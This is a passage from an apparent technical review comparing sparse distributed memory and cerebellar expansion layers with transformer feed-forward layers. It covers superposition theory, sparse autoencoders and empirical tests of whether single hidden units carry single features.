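The best argument for a real correspondence between sparse distributed memory and the cerebellum is that Kanerva began with the problem of finding the best match in a large store, whereas Marr and Albus began with anatomy. Raugh (1989), in *Cerebellar Models of Associative Memory*, considers it noteworthy when models derived from different directions turn out similar. The match is also specific, since the model gives a role to an unusual arrangement in which one climbing fibre controls changes at a single Purkinje cell. The correspondence has also been useful in practice, because features borrowed from the cerebellum reduced forgetting in an artificial network.

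Sparse distributed memory may be general enough to fit many circuits, which would weaken the case for a specific link between the cerebellum and the transformer. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1993) places ordinary computer memory, feed-forward networks and brain circuits within one framework. Hopfield networks, another model of associative memory, are a special case of sparse distributed memory in which each stored pattern has its own location and a query reads from all of them. *Comparison Between Kanerva's SDM and Hopfield‐type Neural Networks* (1988) shows that both kinds of memory store the same amount of information per connection. Other researchers had derived attention from a modern Hopfield network before Bricken and Pehlevan derived it from Kanerva's memory, so the softmax is not evidence of a link to the cerebellum in particular.

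Later engineering has moved further from the brain. *Beyond LLMs, Sparse Distributed Memory, and Neuromorphics* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) replaces the random projections with deterministic algebra and uses the resulting memory to trace academic family trees.

For feed-forward layers, the objection to a correspondence with Kanerva's sparse distributed memory seems stronger than the argument for it. Any layer with keys and values broadly resembles this memory, so only more specific features can count as evidence. The continual-learning experiments tested those features, and the ordinary ReLU network behaved quite differently from the one modified to include them. The ordinary network was a small image classifier, not a transformer, but transformers also lack most of the features that caused this difference. The cerebellum matches sparse distributed memory better, provided that its granule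 cells really are sparsely active during learning.

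## How sparse hidden units relate to superposed features

Each storage location in Kanerva's memory holds parts of many items, although a query activates only a few locations. Similarly, a layer could have few hidden units active at a time while each unit helps represent many features. A layer with a low active fraction therefore may or may not use superposition.

### Few features or few active units

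"Sparsity" can refer to two properties. Feature sparsity means that few of the features a network can represent are present in a given input. Unit sparsity means that few hidden units are active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) orders four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the number of features present, the number of units, the number of features, and the number of possible patterns of present features. For example, with 768 units and 10,000 features, of which up to ten are present at a time, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible patterns. The paper uses "sparsity" to mean that far fewer features are present than there are units, which does not limit how many of the 768 units are active.

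Feature sparsity can occur without unit sparsity. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes an older tradition of computing with random vectors that spread each item evenly over all components, so even a single item makes every component nonzero. Nearly every unit in a SwiGLU layer also has a nonzero output, even when the token has few features.

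Few units may also be active when the input has many features. For example, a sentence may be French, formal, legal and in the past tense, and mention a contract and a date. If a layer's thresholds are high enough, the only active unit may be one that detects French legal text. The vision transformer capped at 128 active units per layer is a real example, because the cap applies no matter how much an image contains.

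### A toy model with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store n features in m dimensions, with m smaller than n. The input x has one number for each feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into h = Wx and then reconstructs it with the same weights:

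x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so WᵀW contains the dot products between all pairs of directions. The vector b holds one learned constant per feature. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more than two.

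The pentagon shows what ReLU and b contribute. Suppose all five directions have length one and every entry of b is −0.31.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: feature 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input: features 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
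| Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias b removes the positive interference. The bias also lowers feature 1's output from 1 to 0.69, which longer feature directions could offset. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output misses both and contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input.

Superposition therefore helps only if such coincidences are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, which gives an expected total squared error of 2p². Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of p. The two strategies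 have equal error at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the error is 0.0002 with superposition and 0.01 without it. A linear readout of the shared dimension explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Superposition can occur even when all features are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this case and distinguishes three outcomes: no superposition, a partial form in which the network drops some features, and a full form in which it represents all of them.

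### How much do features interfere?

Real networks have far more dimensions than two, so a present feature interferes only slightly with each of the others. Two random directions of length one in m dimensions have a dot product of zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√m. If k features are present, their contributions to the readout of an absent feature add up like steps in random directions, so the total grows with √k:

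typical interference ≈ √(k/m)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this estimate and derives the exact distribution, which is close to normal when m is large. The table applies it to 768 dimensions and 10,000 features. Each readout counts a feature as present if its value is above 0.5, and present features have values of about 1.

| Features present | Typical interference | Absent features wrongly counted as present |
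|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.06 on average |
| 20 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.36 | about 800 |

The change from reliable to useless is abrupt and depends much more on how many features are present than on how many are stored. Doubling the stored features to 20,000 would only double the errors in each row, while going from 10 features present to 20 multiplies them by more than 150.

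Quadrupling the number of dimensions would also halve the interference between superposed features. A feed-forward layer gets this benefit only if it applies a nonlinearity after widening its input.

A better readout can recover more features from the same number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k features needs a width that grows roughly with k². Methods that search for a small set of features that could have produced the vector need a width proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the total number of features. With 10,000 features, increasing the number present from 10 to 100 multiplies the required width by about 100 for the linear map and about 7 for the search methods.

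### Compression and expansion in one transformer

Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses its input, whereas granule cells and Kenyon cells form expansion layers. Only the second half of the model, where m numbers feed n ReLU units and negative biases act as thresholds, resembles an expansion layer. But each of these units has input weights that match one feature, while a granule cell samples a few fibres more or less at random.

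Elhage and colleagues mention a neuroscience hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse codes and compress them to send them along a limited number of axons. If this applies to the cerebellum, the mossy fibres would carry the compressed code and the granule cells would expand it again.

In a transformer, the residual stream is the narrow channel, and each feed-forward layer expands it into a wider hidden layer. In T5-Base, the stream has 768 dimensions and each hidden layer has 3,072 units. If the model represents more than 768 features, they have to share the stream's dimensions, and if it represents more than 3,072, a single hidden layer also has too few units for each feature to have its own.

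Asking which feature a single coordinate of the residual stream represents makes little sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model. Rotation can also make coordinates polysemantic without any superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each with its own coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles. In the hidden layer, ReLU acts on each unit separately, so asking what one unit represents is more reasonable.

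Nobody knows how many features a language model uses. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite about twelve million interpretable features that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Those researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. T5-Base has 73,728 hidden units across all its feed-forward layers. This gap is wide enough that hidden units are unlikely to outnumber features, although the two models are not comparable in size and the number of features found depends partly on how many researchers set out to find.

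### Unpacking features

One interpretation is that the hidden layer undoes the compression of features in the residual stream. Each unit's key would point along one feature's direction, its threshold would remove interference from other features, and its value would write whatever should follow from that feature. At first sight, the biological analogy suggests this interpretation, in which the layer is wide, few units are active, and each unit has one meaning.

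This reading does not require each layer to unpack every feature. Different layers could handle different features, and the residual stream would carry the features a layer does not handle past that layer. However, a layer can act on no more features than it has hidden units.

This requires many more units when the layer must detect combinations of features. Li, Jiang and colleagues analyse threshold units that read the AND of every pair of features from one compressed vector. (The AND is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.) When 10 of 10,000 features are present, the vector needs about 1,150 to 1,840 dimensions by their approximate formulas, depending on the thresholds and on how strictly the design must avoid errors. That is only somewhat wider than T5-Base's residual stream, but the design has one readout unit for each pair, or nearly 50 million.

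### Computing on mixed features

On the other reading, features remain spread over many units while the layer computes with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute all pairwise ANDs without a separate unit for each. Every hidden unit connects to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a constant of −1, so its activation is the number of those features present minus one, or zero if none are present. To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the units that connect to both.

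Suppose three units connect to A and B: one also connects to C, one to D and one to E.

| Features present | Unit ABC | Unit ABD | Unit ABE | Average | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

A cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer in every row. The first unit also helps compute A AND C and B AND C, so no unit belongs to a single pair. With more units per pair, coincidences like the one in the second row affect the average less.

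Hänni and colleagues prove that the width required for a layer of this kind grows only as a power of log n when each of n input features has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves superposed, it grows roughly as √n (the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3)). They also sketch a proof that a deep network of width m can emulate a Boolean circuit of width about m^1.5, using extra layers to correct errors between steps.

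### What limits the number of computed features?

Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound on network size by counting how much information the weights must hold. Suppose that changing a layer's weights must allow it to compute any 1,000 ANDs of pairs drawn from 1,000 features, in any order. There are 499,500 pairs, so specifying one output takes about 19 bits and specifying all 1,000 takes about 19,000. If each weight holds four bits, the network needs at least about 4,700 weights, or a square matrix of 69 by 69. This example shows why the minimum width grows with the square root of the number of outputs, although it does not show that 69 units are enough.

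In general, computing F features takes on the order of √(F log F) units, so m units can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit. Storing F features takes far fewer units, since a width proportional to log F can be enough.

| Task | Width, ignoring constant factors | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Store F features | log F | A fixed number present, small errors allowed |
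| Compute all ANDs of n features, each with its own coordinate | (log n)⁸/ε² | A fixed number present, readout error below ε |
| Compute all ANDs of n superposed features | √n/ε², times powers of log n | As above, with a specially designed input code |
| Compute any ordered list of F ANDs: minimum | √(F log F) | Fixed number of layers, fixed number of bits per weight |
| Compute any ordered list of F ANDs: construction | √F · log F | At most two features present |

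The third row seems to beat the fourth. All pairs of n features give F of about n²/2, so a width of √n is roughly F^(1/4), well below √F. Shi and colleagues explain that the tasks differ because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to specify which outputs to compute. Hänni and colleagues achieve m^1.5 in deep networks, while Adler and Shavit, who apply a threshold after every stage, achieve nearly m². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) offers a different explanation for this gap. Shi and colleagues reply that exact readout alone cannot account for the differences, since a readout with a small enough error also becomes exact after a threshold.

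Both papers assume that features are present or absent and that very few are present at once. Extending Adler and Shavit's construction to k features multiplies its size by roughly k·2ᵏ·log n, and k·2ᵏ is about 10,000 when k is 10. The results of Hänni and colleagues apply to very large n. When n is a million features, (log₂ n)⁸ is about 25 billion, so the narrow layer in the second row would be wider than any real one. The theorems make computation on mixed features plausible, but they don't predict how many features a layer of 3,072 units can handle.

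### Small networks that learn mixed codes

Training can produce hidden units that each serve several features when those features are rarely present. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. One feature normally takes two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so without sharing units the network could handle only 20 features. When features were present 30% of the time, each unit served one feature. At 10%, a few units served more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many units had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would reveal only the main feature. Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in the output coordinates of language models.

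The training loss also affects how many features a network handles. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to each of 100 rare features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature then used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's units, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested, which is good evidence that the network uses these patterns to encode the features.

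Other trained networks only partly resemble the theoretical designs. Adler and Shavit report that a technique from their construction, which routes both inputs of an AND to the same set of units, also emerged in small networks trained by gradient descent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs and finds dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' design. All of these tasks are much simpler than predicting text, and language models train on cross-entropy, so the small networks show what is possible but don't establish what language models do.

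### What the analogy explains

Hänni and colleagues' hidden units look much like Marr's granule cells. Each unit has a random set of inputs, all excitatory, and a threshold keeps it silent unless at least two are active. However, a granule cell has only about four inputs, while the number of inputs to each hidden unit grows with the number of features. The two main properties of an expansion layer, its threshold and its width, reduce interference in this design. The threshold removes a unit's response when only one feature is present. Width gives each readout more units to average over, which helps because coincidences that affect one unit mostly do not affect the others.

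Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer can represent all pairwise ANDs of its input features even when its keys are random Gaussian vectors. With m hidden units, the readout error shrinks as 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of units roughly halves the error. This resembles the classical explanation of why the cerebellum has so many granule cells.

The same theorem limits what researchers can infer from the features they find in transformers. If a random layer already makes every AND readable, finding a readable combination does not show that the model uses it.

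### Does a low active fraction mean one feature per unit?

The fly's sparse code is mixed, so sparse activity in brains is not evidence that each hidden unit has a single meaning. Suppose a Kenyon cell has six inputs and fires when any four are active. It then responds to 15 different sets of four inputs, and the odours that activate those sets can be unrelated. If every Kenyon cell responds to 5% of odours, each will respond to about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated ones. An output neuron can still identify an odour because it receives input from many Kenyon cells at once, as in the averages above. The random expansion layer is closer to the second reading of the hidden layer than to the first.

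Hidden units in T5-Base are active for 2.7% of tokens on average. If each feature occurs independently in one token in 10,000 and always activates its unit, a unit active at that rate could respond to about 270 features. Elhage and colleagues note that many features of language, such as references to little-known people, are probably rarer than one in a million. At one in a million, the unit could respond to about 27,000 features. A unit that is rarely active can therefore still respond to many features if each is rare enough. In the network with 100 features and 50 units, a single feature activates only 10% to 14% of the units, yet every unit responds to more than one feature.

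Strong pressure towards inactivity can push features into separate units. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition in their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on hidden activations, the same kind of penalty that Cetin and colleagues applied to a language model. However, this raised the toy models' loss, in effect because they dropped the less important features. The penalised language model lost little accuracy, which could mean that it had few features to drop or that its units still mixed features.

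Brains may also have more reason than transformers to dedicate a unit to each feature. Elhage and colleagues argue that if only active units used computing power, a network could replace a mixed unit with several dedicated ones using almost no extra computation. In an ordinary transformer, silent units take as much computation as active ones unless the software skips them, so sharing units saves computation. A brain would have less reason to share cells if spare cells used little energy and spikes used a lot. Even then, a granule cell's few inputs would limit what it can detect, and a fibre may itself carry a mixture of features.

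### Sparse autoencoders as expansion layers

Researchers who want one feature per unit usually train a sparse autoencoder. It takes a model's activation vector h as input, widens it and then tries to reproduce it:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

where E and D are learned weights and b and c are learned constants. The vector z has many entries, and training keeps most of them at zero. Each column of D is a direction that ideally represents one feature. This is the second half of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, applied to activations whose features nobody knows in advance, followed by a step that compresses them again.

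A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is closer in shape to an expansion layer than a feed-forward layer is. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the number of dictionary entries should be about the square of the activation's width. For T5-Base's residual stream that would be 589,824 entries, an expansion ratio of 768. This is about four times the human cerebellum's ratio, which is about 200 by the highest published count, while the feed-forward layer's ratio is one-fiftieth of the cerebellum's. Sparsity is also part of the autoencoder's objective rather than a by-product, and the same may be true in the brain.

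| | Feed-forward layer, T5-Base | Sparse autoencoder | Kenyon cells, fruit fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion ratio | 4 | Chosen by researchers, often far above 4 | 15 to 38 |
| Source of sparsity | By-product of training | Part of the training objective | Thresholds and inhibition |
| Keys | Trained to improve the model's predictions | Trained to reconstruct activations from few entries | Largely random |
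| Output | An update to the residual stream | A copy of the input | Signals that guide behaviour |

The autoencoder matches these circuits less closely in function, because it reconstructs its input, whereas Purkinje cells and the fly's output neurons use the expanded code to produce something new. A transcoder is more similar to them. Shi and colleagues describe transcoders as extending the autoencoder's method from activations to the computation of part of a model. A transcoder for a feed-forward layer takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output through a much wider sparse layer. Like hidden units and granule cells, its entries have keys that detect something and values that contribute to a new result.

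Neither tool is part of the model it describes. The transformer never calculates z, so a sparse dictionary whose entries have clear meanings does not show that the transformer has such an expansion layer. A dictionary can also split one feature into several entries, as Shi and colleagues note, so its size is not a count of the model's features.

Shi and colleagues also review an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. On several common evaluations, these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones. This weakens the claim that a high score shows an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. But the result is less surprising given the theory of expansion layers, in which random keys already work well.

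## Tests of whether single hidden units carry single features

Experiments on trained transformers have found some hidden units that carry one feature and others that carry hundreds, though the results depend a good deal on how researchers test the units.

### 512 hidden units and 4,096 features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, all using ReLU. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team recorded the layer's hidden activations at 8 billion points in the training text and trained sparse autoencoders on them, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 entries, eight for each hidden unit.

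One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this entry, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single hidden unit responds to Arabic script as selectively. Only one unit had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 contained it. The unit whose activity most resembles the entry's responds to a mixture of languages other than English. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a very similar entry (correlation 0.91), so the feature is probably not an accident of one training run.

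To compare typical dictionary entries with typical hidden units, one of the researchers rated how clear the meanings of 162 of them were, without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median entry scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite clear. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which the language model Claude used written explanations to judge which tokens an entry or unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for units, compared with 50% for guessing.

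The dictionary captures only part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the hidden activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested whether units differ between early and late layers, which a one-layer model can't show, by training classifiers on larger models that could use only a few hidden units to detect a feature. Early layers represented many features in superposition, using combinations of units, while middle layers had some units that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

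### Competition between units

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier tried to train models with clearer units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of weighted sums for all the hidden units in a layer. With this function, units compete. Weighted sums of 3, 1, 1 and 0 become 2.27, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, while four equal sums of 1 become 0.25 each. A feature with its own unit therefore keeps most of its strength, and a feature spread evenly over many units loses most of it. The effect resembles inhibition by Golgi cells or APL.

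*Softmax Linear Units* reports that changing the activation function significantly increased the share of hidden units in which people recognised a concept in blind tests, with little loss of performance. But it also reports evidence that the change may have hidden other features and made them even harder to interpret. This is possible because the new function shrinks weak activations without removing them, so later layers can still use them.

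Bricken and colleagues describe a more extreme attempt that allowed only one hidden unit to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because the model cannot represent anything by a combination of units, but some units still responded to several unrelated features. They explain this with an example in which a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The model has one hidden unit, which is either on or off.

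| Unit is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's token | Tokens of B, C and D equally likely | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | Tokens of A and B equally likely | Tokens of C and D equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The unit with two meanings gives better predictions, so training with cross-entropy favours it. This argument applies only when units are scarce, since with four units each feature could have its own. Language models probably have fewer units than features. A mild L1 penalty can reduce a layer to 29 active units with little loss of accuracy, but each of those units could still represent several features.

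### Benchmark scores for hidden units

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated each hidden unit as a dictionary entry and scored it with SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 hidden units. One column gives results with only the ten most active units kept for each token, and another gives results for a transformer with random, untrained weights.

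| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | All hidden units | Ten most active units | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic explanation (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removal of a spurious correlation (higher is better) | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
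| Share of output variance explained | 70% | 100% | 16% | 100% |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property such as sentiment from the activations. Hidden units scored almost as well as the autoencoder, but the random transformer scored only 0.029 lower than the hidden units, so most of the score doesn't depend on training. This fits the theory of expansion layers, in which random keys preserve a lot of information about the input, and a text's sentiment is often apparent from its words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.879 for the autoencoder, 0.876 for hidden units and 0.837 for the random transformer. The margins of error for the trained models are about 0.10 to 0.16, much larger than any of these differences, so the test doesn't separate hidden units from autoencoders and barely separates either from a random network.

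For the automatic explanation score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a unit, then uses the summary to predict whether new texts will activate it. Hidden units scored closer to the random transformer than to the autoencoder. When only the ten most active units per token were counted, hidden units nearly matched the autoencoder. This suggests that strong activations are easier to explain than weak ones, which is consistent with Haider and colleagues' work on activation ranges.

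However, those ten units explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the output depends on the thousands of other units, so interpreting only the strongest few would miss most of what the layer does. The autoencoders explain 70% and 59% respectively, although they were trained specifically to explain this variance.

The absorption score measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", splits across several entries. Hidden units did better than the autoencoder here, but so did the random transformer. A low score may mean only that the concept had no clear entry to begin with.

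In the spurious correlation test, researchers try to remove one concept, such as gender, from a classifier for another, such as profession, using only 20 entries. The autoencoder did about four times as well as the hidden units. One would expect this if such concepts are spread over far more than 20 units, but Ye and colleagues found this measure very unstable.

### Similar scores from different features

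One of the researchers also looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 hidden units, 50 autoencoder entries and 50 transcoder entries. The researcher found a pattern in 14 of the hidden units, 15 of the autoencoder entries and 27 of the transcoder entries. Geva and colleagues' students had found a pattern for every key, but they studied a different model and counted a pattern if it appeared in just three of 25 fragments.

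The near tie between units and autoencoder entries seems to contradict the ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where entries were far clearer than units. The results may differ because Ye and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, which can make a polysemantic unit appear to have one meaning. The two studies also used different models and autoencoders, and each relied on one person's judgement.

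Methods can score similarly and still find different features. Ye and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each hidden unit's value vector with the closest output direction in a transcoder for the same layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 5.7% of hidden units had a match above 0.9, and 41% had no match above 0.3. Of the transcoder's entries, 66% had no match above 0.3 among the hidden units.

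The transcoder may have split polysemantic units into their parts. If a unit's value were the sum of n equally strong features at right angles to one another, its similarity to each would be 1/√n. A similarity below 0.3 would then require at least 12 features. Alternatively, the transcoder may have produced features that the layer does not use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

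### What a random transformer can and cannot imitate

Sparse autoencoders can also get good scores on random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic measures do not separate a trained model from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with nearly random directions, mentioned earlier, raise a similar doubt about whether good scores depend on the directions an autoencoder learns.

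Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, then trained an autoencoder on the resulting random model. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

Random transformers score high partly because even a random network passes on information about which token it received, and a language model can easily explain an entry that responds to one word. Such an entry may get as high an automatic score as one that responds to a more abstract feature that only a trained model could have.

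Changing an activation and observing the effect on the model's output provides better evidence. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them, so a sensible effect on the output could not have been copied from its training data. When Bricken and colleagues held an autoencoder entry at a high value, the model generated text that matched their interpretation of the entry. Researchers can run the same test on hidden units.

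### Which units choose between "is" and "are"?

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits of hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test uses pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures the model's preference for the right verb form as the score for that form minus the score for the wrong one.

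For each hidden unit, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two phrases by an estimate of how strongly the preference depends on that activation. They obtained the estimate for all units at once by working backwards through a simplified copy of the model, in which the nonlinear steps behave as linear ones for the phrase in question. They ranked the units using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, kept those with the highest scores and froze all the others at their average activation. They then tested this reduced model on 40 new pairs per type and calculated

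faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the full model − baseline)

where the baseline is the preference when every unit is frozen. About 200 hidden units gave a faithfulness close to 1. Freezing only those units removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as small.

Earlier studies had compared autoencoders with the coordinates of the layer's output. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of those coordinates. This is good evidence that hidden units are a more natural description of the model than output coordinates, which are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream.

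### A small circuit among many active units

Two hundred units is far fewer than the number that matter for a typical token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that about 6,900 units per layer had to remain active in this model, or roughly 220,000 across its 32 layers. A made-up example with four units shows why both figures can be right.

| Hidden unit | Activation for "The parents" | Activation for "The parent" | Effect per unit of activation on "are" minus "is" |
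|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

The effects add up to 3 for "The parents" and −3 for "The parent", so the model gives the right verb a higher probability in both cases. Three of the four units are active for each phrase. But units 1 and 3 have the same activation for both, and freezing them at their averages of 5 and 1 changes nothing. The circuit consists of units 2 and 4 and has a faithfulness of 1.

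The units outside such a circuit may still be essential, for example for predicting that a verb should come next. Freezing them at their averages preserves whatever they contribute to every sentence, while Szatkowski and colleagues set units to zero, which removes that contribution. A small circuit for one contrast is therefore compatible with any fraction of units being active.

The test also does not show that each unit in the circuit has only one meaning. Its phrases differ only in grammatical number, so the result would be the same if every unit also responded to Korean text.

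A second experiment comes closer to testing what individual units represent. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 important units and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

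Changing only the activation of one unit from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions of this kind. Yona and colleagues got similar results with units for well-known people and places. Other units fit their groups less well. One in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The 23 units are also fewer than a tenth of those the method found.

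### Do the same units recur?

If a task relies on a few units with fixed meanings, the same units should matter each time the model performs it. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they identified the 10% of hidden units that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the units in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

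These recurring units made up only about 4% of a typical example's list, and almost no units appeared in at least 85% of the lists. The circuits were still specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit did.

The low recurrence does not refute the result for verbs. Ten percent of a model's hidden units is at least 23,000, compared with about 200 in the verb circuit. A list that long must include many units with little effect, and these could easily change from one example to the next. Recurrence remained low in shorter lists, but even the shortest contained 1% of the units, or more than 2,000. The verb test also uses sentences with nearly identical structures, whereas two science questions may have little in common and so need different units, even if every unit has a single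 meaning.

Autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B recurred only slightly more often than hidden units and were about as specific to their tasks, so polysemantic units are probably not the main reason for the low recurrence. The results cast doubt on the idea that each task has a fixed list of units, especially since the circuits found by two methods of ranking units shared, on average, only 16% of their combined units.

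High specificity also does not prove that a unit has a single meaning, because the unit could both help with addition and respond to something that none of the other five tasks contains.

### Making fewer units active

Some researchers have tried to make units easier to interpret by changing the architecture. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced each feed-forward layer with a large pool of units that have no activation function. A separate gating network scores the units and selects eight in each of several parallel channels. To reduce computation, it scores the rows and columns of a grid, so 2,000 scores are enough to choose among a million units. Each selected unit multiplies its linear response to the input by its gating score, and the results are summed as in an ordinary layer.

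The largest models have about 4 billion parameters and use less than 0.1% of their feed-forward parameters for any one token. They predicted text about as well as or better than other designs trained with the same amount of computation. Adding ReLU, GELU or Swish to the units made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, raising its perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Selecting units seems to provide all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

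Schug used a much smaller model, with four layers and trained on simple children's stories, to test whether the layer was understandable. Similar tokens often selected similar sets of units. The sets for characters' names resembled one another, and the sets most similar to the one for "dog" included some for other animals. The closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection. Swapping the sets selected for two nouns moved the model's predictions partway towards the adjective that usually follows the other noun. This shows that combinations of units carry meaning, but the study did not test whether single units do.

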